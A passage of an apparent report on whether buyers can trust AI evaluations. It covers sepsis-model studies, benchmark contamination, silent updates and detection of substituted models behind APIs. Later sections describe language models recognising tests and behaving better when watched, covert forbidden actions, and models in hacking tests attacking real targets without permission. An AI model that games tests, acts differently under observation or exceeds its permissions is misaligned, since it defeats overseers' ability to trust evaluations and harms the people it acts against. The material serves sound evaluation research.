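Even if the model had detected every case of sepsis with the same specificity, about 70 per cent of its alerts would still have been false. Detecting a third of cases, it would have needed a specificity of nearly 98 per cent for half its alerts to be true. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because the model classified 80 per cent of stays correctly, whereas a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93 per cent of the time.

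The sensitivity and specificity a supplier reports are of limited use to a buyer who doesn't know how common the condition is among its own patients. The same is true of software that looks for fraudulent claims or for weapons in luggage.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the study. Jercich quotes Epic as saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and ordinary ward nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model and that each had to tune it. It pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that this study associated the tool with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths from sepsis.

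The point about thresholds is fair for false alerts, though Michigan did use a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it missed at 6. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. The study of deaths measured something much closer to what hospitals want, but it compared patients before and after a hospital switched the alerts on, so other changes in care over that time could account for some of the difference.

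Epic's best argument concerned the 183 patients whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, finding one such patient takes a little over six hours of nursing time, which could be well worth it. The estimate is optimistic, because the model can flag the same patient many times and staff who hear mostly false alarms may stop responding. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know what the alerts add to the care its staff already give, as well as the AUC and the share of false alerts.

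Epic released a revised model in 2022. It is a large set of decision trees that each hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading organisations had helped choose that definition.

The change worked fairly well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained the model. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the original at every site. Counting only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUC by no more than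 0.03, so the new model's performance depends much less on what doctors have already noticed.

Most alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20 per cent of its alerts were true. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but 26 per cent of its alerts were true, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

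The 60 per cent figure also excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them received a usable warning, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases there.

Two other studies each tested the revised model in more than one way on a single group of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used patients from Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and compared the model's scores with three official definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used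 patients from Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts, and compared two ways of counting the model's results, by patient and by prediction.

| Hospitals | How the researchers tested the revised model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | Per patient, definition for hospital quality reports | 0.94 |
| Mass General Brigham | Per patient, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| Mass General Brigham | Per patient, definition for public health surveillance | 0.85 |
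| Tufts | Per patient, Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |
| Tufts | Per prediction, Sepsis-3 | 0.62 |
| Tufts | Per prediction, with repeat alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 |

The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition. Among 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases, while the definition used for quality reports identified 2,366. The model had a higher AUC under the quality-report definition, but a larger share of its alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as having sepsis.

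The difference at Tufts comes from what counts as one trial. In the per-patient test, the researchers used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. But a nurse doesn't know when sepsis will begin and has to respond to alerts as they come. In the per-prediction test, the researchers checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight. Counted this way, false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Muting repeat alerts made the results worse, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. Tufts used the model without local retraining, and its AUC of 0.62 may be unusually low. Wong, Currey and colleagues also tested the model per prediction, over the next 12 hours, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

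By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model, and more than 100 still used the original. Their experience supports the fourth premise in part, because many hospitals relied for years on a score that measured the wrong thing, misled by tests that others had designed. But it also counts against the premise, because researchers discovered the problem by testing the model with records that hospitals already keep, without needing to understand its inner workings. Mass General Brigham tested the revised model before deciding whether to use it, by letting it run for more than five months without showing staff the scores.

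Patel and colleagues also show that a supplier's figures can be right. They pooled independent studies of another Epic product, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will deteriorate, and found an AUC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's figures. For a tool that predicts the need for end-of-life care, the independent figure was 0.76 and Epic's was 0.89. A hospital couldn't have told from Epic's figures alone which ones independent studies would support.

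### Damaged houses and struggling students

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a machine-learning system to assess damage to buildings from aerial photographs after disasters. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. FEMA officials also expected it to be less accurate in regions its training images did not cover. They suggested improvements to the supplier but kept no record of their suggestions. FEMA then chose to keep the supplier for another 12 months. By February 2026 the agency had retired the system.

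The expected trouble in new regions is a clear case of doubtful external validity. To reweight its test results for the local mix of buildings, as with the truck detector in fog, an agency would need housing records or people on the ground, because it can't count the buildings of each type with a model that confuses the types. GAO gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how many homes the model misjudged. The missing record may have been the more serious failure, since other FEMA staff who used the same contract in another state had no easy way to learn of the problem.

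The Department of Veterans Affairs handled a similar decision better, at least at first. It had commissioned software to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. According to GAO, officials retired the software before regular use began because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. They had asked what the software would add, the same question raised by the case of the 183 sepsis patients. But they too failed to record what they had learned, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

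In education, a product can be designed to predict the wrong thing. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will drop out, so that advisers can offer help. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note that critics consider the likelihood of dropping out a poor proxy for needing help. They studied records from a college in Ontario where international students had usually finished their courses, so the model rated these students as likely to succeed. An international student struggling with coursework in a third language may therefore never be flagged to an adviser. The college could verify that the model predicts dropout accurately and still send its advisers to the wrong students.

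### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

Unlike a hospital's sepsis alarm, a general-purpose language model has no single purpose, so its buyer often has to judge it by public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed method of marking. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, uses school word problems and is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. An answer is marked correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

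In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles harder ones.

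Reused questions bring another problem. Contamination occurs when test questions, often with their answers, are in the data that a developer trained the model on. Developers collect much of that data from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available, so this can happen without any intention to cheat. If a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a fraction *m* of those right from memory and a fraction *a* of the rest right by its own ability, its score is

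(1 − c)a + cm.

If a quarter of the test questions have leaked (*c* = 0.25), and the model answers 95 per cent of those correctly (*m* = 0.95) but only 60 per cent of new questions (*a* = 0.60), it scores 69 per cent. A buyer can't calculate the 60 per cent from the 69 per cent without knowing *c* and *m*, which suppliers rarely publish and may not know.

Testers can avoid contamination by writing new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. So contamination can seriously inflate one model's score while barely affecting a competitor's, which makes it hard to correct for in a ranking.

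Selection can also inflate leaderboard ratings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues reported that some large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high by chance alone. A 20-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of votes against it, which is a small advantage but enough to reorder models with similar ratings.

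The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the data from the site's votes. Such data can help a developer tune a model to the kinds of questions visitors ask. The operators rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that any developer could submit more models. Even a fair vote would have limited construct validity for most agencies, because it measures which answer visitors prefer, and a visitor who asks about tenancy law usually can't tell whether the answer is correct.

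Bean and colleagues mainly judged benchmarks by their designers' descriptions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, but benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often produced only weakly correlated rankings. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, made two benchmarks agree more closely than a shared subject did.

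Agencies that ask suppliers about discrimination have reason to worry about BBQ, a set of questions about social bias that developers often report as their only bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A supplier could therefore improve its "bias" score by selling a model that reasons better but treats people no more fairly. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove either invalid, because they may measure different but legitimate meanings of the same word. Even so, a buyer who sees only the word "bias" can't tell which meaning was measured.

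### Whether general ability is enough

Suppose a city housing office wants a model to draft replies to tenants. Model A scores 94 per cent on a public benchmark of multiple-choice law questions and model B scores 90. In the office's post, 70 per cent of letters contain all the necessary facts, and A handles 95 per cent of these correctly, against 92 per cent for B. The other letters leave out something essential, such as the date the tenancy began, and the right reply is to ask for it. A does so 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. B does so 80 per cent of the time. Their overall results are

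A: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 ≈ 79 per cent
B: 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 88 per cent.

The benchmark couldn't have revealed this, because every one of its questions has an answer among the choices.

A supplier might object that the example is contrived, since a model that is good at one task is usually good at others. There is solid evidence that performance carries over in this way. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. They also cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. If a single underlying ability drives most results, the housing office could buy the model with the best public scores.

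But those correlations come from a very mixed field. The 53 models included some with half a billion parameters and others with hundreds of billions, and the small ones do badly at nearly everything. An office chooses from a shortlist of strong models with similar scores. Suppose public scores have a correlation *r* of 0.9 with performance on the office's task across the whole field, and scores on the shortlist are only a fifth as spread out, so *u* = 0.2. The correlation within the shortlist is then

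ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) ≈ 0.38.

If scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher public score is better at the task about 86 per cent of the time when comparing any two models in the whole field, but only about 62 per cent when both are on the shortlist.

Rankings also leave out how well a model performs. A model could come first on both the public benchmark and the office's letters while scoring 95 per cent on the benchmark and 60 per cent on the letters. Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, the office would still send out wrong advice in two letters out of five. General ability is a good basis for leaving weak models off the shortlist, especially for offices whose work closely resembles the benchmarks. To choose between A and B, the office would do better to try both on 300 of its own past letters that neither supplier has seen. If B were truly nine or ten points better on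 such letters, it would almost certainly score higher in this test.

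## Whether the system tested is the system that will be used

Suppose the housing office tries both models on its 300 letters and buys model B. The result applies to the version and settings of B used that week, but tenants will get their replies from whatever the supplier is running next year. So even a well-designed test may give only partial grounds for confidence, which is the fourth premise of the argument from opacity. The supplier may have changed the system since the test, the service may run a different model from the one in the contract, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

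### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

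OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results on its fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. None of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

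A company whose staff used ChatGPT could have tested GPT-4o in March and found that it pointed out the flaws in a bad business plan. By 25 April, the product with the same name might have praised that plan. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, so the company would have had no obvious reason to test again. A second test would have revealed the change only if it included some bad plans.

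OpenAI noticed the fault within days and explained it in unusual detail. That is a reason to rely on a supplier that watches its product closely. But the fault was easy to see in ordinary conversations, and hundreds of millions of people were using the product. An update that made the model slightly worse at tenancy law would have produced far fewer complaints.

### Why old results may not apply to a new version

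In ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to one part of a program can't affect another. But retraining an AI model changes parameters that it uses for all its tasks. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave one of Meta's small Llama models further training on computer code. A statistical test then detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages unrelated to code. A supplier therefore can't promise that an update meant for programmers won't change the housing office's letters.

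The simplest response is to repeat the test after each update. If reading one reply takes three minutes, checking 300 takes 15 hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in a little under a year, so repeating the test after each one would have taken about 75 hours. A city can spare that much staff time, but it needs to be told about each update.

The ministry with the truck detector can use a cheaper method, because the detector gives only two possible answers. A new version can be wrong about a photograph only if the old version was wrong too, or if the two versions disagree. Let *d* be the share of photographs on which they disagree. Then

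p_new ≤ p_old + d.

Suppose earlier tests put the old version's failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The ministry runs both versions on 30,000 fresh photographs, and they never disagree. By the zero-failure bound, the disagreement rate *d* is also below 1 in 10,000, so the new version's failure rate is below 2 in 10,000. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent. Nobody has to label the photographs, and if the versions disagree on 60 of them, an analyst needs to look only at those 60. The same comparison could help lawyers decide whether an update calls for a new legal review.

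This works badly for language models, which rarely word a letter the same way twice. Someone has to judge whether two replies differ in substance, which takes about as long as marking them.

### Retired versions and unannounced changes

Buyers can often avoid surprise updates by choosing a dated version of a model, which the supplier promises not to change, but the supplier will eventually retire that version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives a recent example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a replacement. A buyer that wanted to check 30,000 answers from the new model, at three minutes each, would have needed about five people working full time until the deadline. OpenAI had scheduled its tool for running such tests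 to close on the same day, so some buyers of its models also had to rebuild their tests.

Some changes come without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to look for them. A buyer's software usually reaches a language model through an API, a connection that carries text to the supplier's computers and brings the answer back. The model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some services report the logarithms of the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages from neighbouring periods:

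S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where ā_i is the average log probability of token *i* in one period, b̄_i is its average in the next, and *n* is the number of different tokens. A sudden jump in *S* suggests that something has changed.

They followed 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one within a year. The rate differed a good deal between providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation. This is strong evidence that their rate is below the average, but it could still be about 0.4 a year.

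The method can't tell a new model from new software on the provider's graphics chips, and new software may make no practical difference to a buyer. The researchers asked four of the providers what had happened, but two would not share details and two did not reply. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reported them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. It looks for inputs on which a model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, so that even a slight change to the model alters which one it produces.

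Editing the system prompt can also change a product while its parameters stay the same. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a version with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the other.

### When the world changes and the model stays the same

A buyer that freezes everything still has to deal with drift, in which operating conditions move away from the data the developers used for training and testing. According to GAO, members of Congress have raised concerns about federal purchases, including the risk that a model's performance will degrade over time.

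Michigan Medicine reported that in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Epic's original sepsis model produced 43 per cent more alerts a day across 24 American hospitals, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Nurses therefore received more than twice as many alerts per patient, even though nobody had altered the model. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But a hospital that had chosen its alert threshold in 2019 to suit the number of nurses on a ward could no longer rely on that threshold.

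Drift can change how often each condition occurs, or how often the system fails in it. If fog becomes more common, the ministry can reweight its old results. The old results are no help if the enemy buys a new kind of truck, because the failure rates themselves change. Changes in the law are the extreme case. When a government raises the income limit for a benefit, a model that learned from last year's decisions will go on refusing people who now qualify, even if it agrees perfectly with last year's answers.

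Buyers can detect drift by checking a sample of live cases, but slowly. Suppose the error rate of an agency's system has risen from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, and a supervisor rechecks 100 random decisions a week. Over four weeks, the supervisor should find about 4 errors at the old rate and 12 at the new one. If the agency investigates whenever there are 9 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2 per cent of four-week periods, and will catch the increase within the first four weeks about 85 per cent of the time. In those four weeks, a system that decides 5,000 cases a week will make about 400 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old rate.

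### How to check which model a service is running

Many organisations buy access to a language model from an intermediary. Some intermediaries are hosting companies, which run models whose developers have published the parameters. Others are gateways, which connect customers to several developers' models through one account. An intermediary can save money by quietly using a smaller model or by quantising the right one, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. In either case, test results from the genuine model may not apply to the service the buyer receives.

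Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, addresses this question statistically by testing whether two collections of text come from the same source.

1. The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and ten more from a trusted copy of the model with the same settings. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.
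3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. Let *A* be the average count for pairs from the trusted copy, *B* the average for pairs from the service and *C* the average for mixed pairs. The distance between the two sources is D = A + B − 2C.
4. The tester mixes all the answers together, deals them into two random groups and calculates *D* again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real *D* is larger than nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation.

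To see why *D* works, suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two from the service match with probability 0.5, and so does one from each. *D* is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both sources answered "yes" 80 per cent of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and *D* would be zero.

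The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent in simulations with models that the researchers had quantised or otherwise altered. They then tried it, for less than a dollar per check, on 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, so the expected number of false alarms was less than one. Amazon's Bedrock was among the services with the most flagged endpoints, while all of Microsoft's Azure endpoints passed.

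Quantisation or an unusual setting can change a model's text, so a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily running a different model. But some of the flagged endpoints differed from the genuine Llama model about as much as another company's model did.

### What the rates look like in 2026

Later studies of less official sellers found larger discrepancies. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a program to recognise models by how they reason and format their answers. It correctly identified 97 per cent of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service. They also tested nine gateways that offered GPT-5. The program recognised at least 89 per cent of answers as GPT-5 at five of these gateways, but only 13 per cent at the lowest-scoring one.

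*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without saying how they obtain it. The study identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. It checked eight models at each of three popular services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed an identity test. In a controlled trial, the test wrongly failed about 3 per cent of genuine endpoints, so test error alone would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures. These results are only weak evidence about what happens when a government department buys directly from a developer, but the researchers who wrote those papers presumably also thought they were using the genuine models.

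The study also shows that a service can pass an identity test and still perform badly. All three services passed the test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a set of medical exam questions the model scored about 37 per cent through each of them, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish why. A hospital that had checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop, which its own medical questions would have revealed. A different model can also match the advertised one on some tests. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public parameters. The two models score within two percentage points of each other on a set of graduate-level science questions, but on competition mathematics GPT-4o mini scores 14 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3 per cent.

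### What output comparisons miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest provider could avoid detection and found that quantising the model is often enough. The programs they trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also barely changed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test before quantisation and 77.8 per cent after. A substitute this similar probably does no harm to the average answer, but a buyer that needs a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 can't tell from a benchmark score whether the substitute meets that requirement.

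Providers can also replace the model for only some requests. If a share *ε* of answers comes from a substitute, the distance in the equality test shrinks to

D_mixed = ε² × D_full.

If a fifth of the answers are replaced, the signal is a twenty-fifth as strong as when all of them are, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues found in experiments that when 20 per cent of the answers came from a quantised model, the test's detection rate fell to about its false-alarm rate.

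A test can also flag honest providers, because the same model can produce different outputs on different services. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked services for random numbers and compared the patterns, which vary from model to model. Among providers offering the same model, 14 of 15 pairs differed detectably, which the researchers attributed to quantisation and differences in the software that runs the models. Requiring identical patterns is therefore too strict, since a buyer that did so would accuse nearly every provider of serving a different model.

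*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Unusual settings tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that and then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings, and it flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints no more than 7 per cent of the time. When the company gave two older methods, including the equality test, the same allowance for honest variation, they detected none of the 10 per cent substitution in the settings compared. But API-TAIL also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

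All of these methods need a reference to compare the service with. If the model's parameters are public, the buyer can run a copy or pay someone else to do so. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's service. A customer who buys directly from the developer can therefore check whether the model has changed since last month, but not whether it was originally the model advertised.

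Some recent chips offer a firmer guarantee, because they have a protected area that can certify which program and parameters produced an answer. Cai and colleagues found that using it reduced the output of a busy server by less than 3 per cent. The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to the arrangement. An easier option for a buyer that keeps the model on its own computers is to calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the checksum of the version it tested. Changing a single parameter would change the code.

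### Volkswagen's test detector

A system can also behave differently in use even if it is exactly the one the buyer tested. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

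Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect emissions tests, so investigators could look for it and courts could hold people responsible. The nearest equivalent in AI is for a provider to recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, another tactic that Cai and colleagues consider. This is much harder when buyers test with their own data, which the provider has never seen.

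Language models can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. They learn from text containing many descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios are often a little too neat to be real. A model that recognises tests may therefore have no separate detector to find. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing report published with the model in September 2025, that the model had said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester.

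### How much recognition can distort a result

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of test cases. It misbehaves in a fraction *f*₁ of the cases that it recognises and *f*₂ of those that it doesn't. The tester measures

r·f₁ + (1 − r)·f₂.

If the model never classifies real use as a test, the buyer will see misbehaviour at the rate *f*₂. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the cases it doesn't classify as tests, and never in the cases it does. If *r* is 13 per cent, the tester measures a rate of 1.74 per cent, which is close to the buyer's rate. If *r* is 90 per cent, the tester measures 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the buyer's rate. There is no distortion if *f*₁ and *f*₂ are equal, whatever the value of *r*.

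*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models behave the same way in testing as in use. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared models' behaviour with and without remarks about being tested, and inserted such remarks into the models' written reasoning. The remarks had little effect on benchmark results in the openly available models they studied. But experiments from 2025 found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, meaning forbidden steps that they conceal. Part of the improvement that developers had credited to safety training may therefore have come from models recognising the test. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising tests in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

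These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers studied different models and different behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that measures of test recognition are only weakly related. Of 15 correlations between them, one was statistically significant. A supplier's statement that its model has "low evaluation awareness" therefore means little unless the supplier also says how it measured this.

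The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered the problem in an investigation this year. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of models' hacking abilities in July, run with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, in which some models acted against real people and organisations without permission. In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had done so. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, unless it didn't believe what they told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better results could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or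 both.

The figure of 13 per cent is best read as a minimum, because researchers can count only the suspicions that a model expresses, and its visible reasoning is an incomplete record. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then got safer scores on such tests without mentioning that they were being tested.

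This is less of a problem for ordinary tests of competence. Research described in the same paper found that models were more sensitive to signs of a safety test than to signs of a capability test. A buyer can also make it practically impossible for a model to recognize a test of routine work, because a model can respond only to differences in what it receives. If the housing office mixes its 300 past letters into the day's post, in the same format and with the same system prompt, only their dates set them apart, and the office can change those. West Virginia's researchers did much the same when they took the cars out on the road. The approach fails for rare and dangerous situations. A bank that wants to know whether an agent would help conceal a fraud has to stage one, and the agent may notice that it is staged.

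### Which purchases are most affected

| Purchase | Change after the test | A different model in service | Recognition of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on the buyer's own computers | Drift, and updates that the buyer installs | A checksum rules it out | Hardly any |
| Language model bought from its developer | Updates, retirement and drift | The buyer has no independent reference | Mostly in safety tests |
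| Language model bought through a host or gateway | The same, with changes by the intermediary as well | Most likely here, and partly detectable | Mostly in safety tests |
| Agent that takes actions by itself | The same, plus changes in the tools and websites it uses | Depends on who runs the model | Most serious, because dangerous situations have to be staged |

A hospital with a fixed X-ray classifier is in the best position. The classifier processes one image at a time and has no information about tests or regulators. It may still need testing again when the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, as the detector that relied on the word PORTABLE did. The city that gets its chatbot through a gateway needs to know which model produced its test results, whether the gateway still runs that model, and how long the developer will keep it available.

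## What suppliers report about their own systems

Buyers need some information that only the supplier can give them, such as which version of a model the supplier is running, which examples the model was trained on and how often other customers have complained. The fifth premise of the argument from opacity is that the supplier's word is not enough. Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate because they profit from each sale, but most also have a reason to be honest because they hope to sell again. Which reason is stronger varies a good deal by product.

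### The market for lemons

When sellers know more about a product than buyers do, economists speak of information asymmetry. In "The Market for 'Lemons'", an article from 1970, George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how it can ruin a market. (A lemon is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad.)

Suppose cities want software that checks applications for building permits, and half the products on sale are good. A good one is worth $100,000 to a city and costs its supplier $70,000 to build, test and support. A bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If cities could tell them apart, they would buy the good software for something between $70,000 and $100,000, and both sides would gain. A city that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value,

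0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $60,000.

At that price, a good supplier loses $10,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Cities then find that only bad software is left, so they pay no more than $20,000.

This outcome depends on the share *g* of products that are good. Good suppliers can stay in business as long as 100*g* + 20(1 − *g*) is at least 70, which means that at least five products in eight must be good. Even then, each supplier could save up to $60,000 by skimping on development and testing, and its price wouldn't fall, because buyers couldn't see the difference. If enough suppliers did this, the share would drop below five in eight.

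Unlike Akerlof's used-car sellers, who know which cars are bad, a supplier of AI may not know how well its own product works, especially if it built the product on another company's model. Epic apparently believed its first figures for its sepsis alarm, but they measured the wrong thing. If a supplier has never tested its software on a city's permit applications, neither the supplier nor the city knows how well it will handle them, and requiring the supplier to disclose what it knows won't help much.

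### What 39 suppliers disclosed

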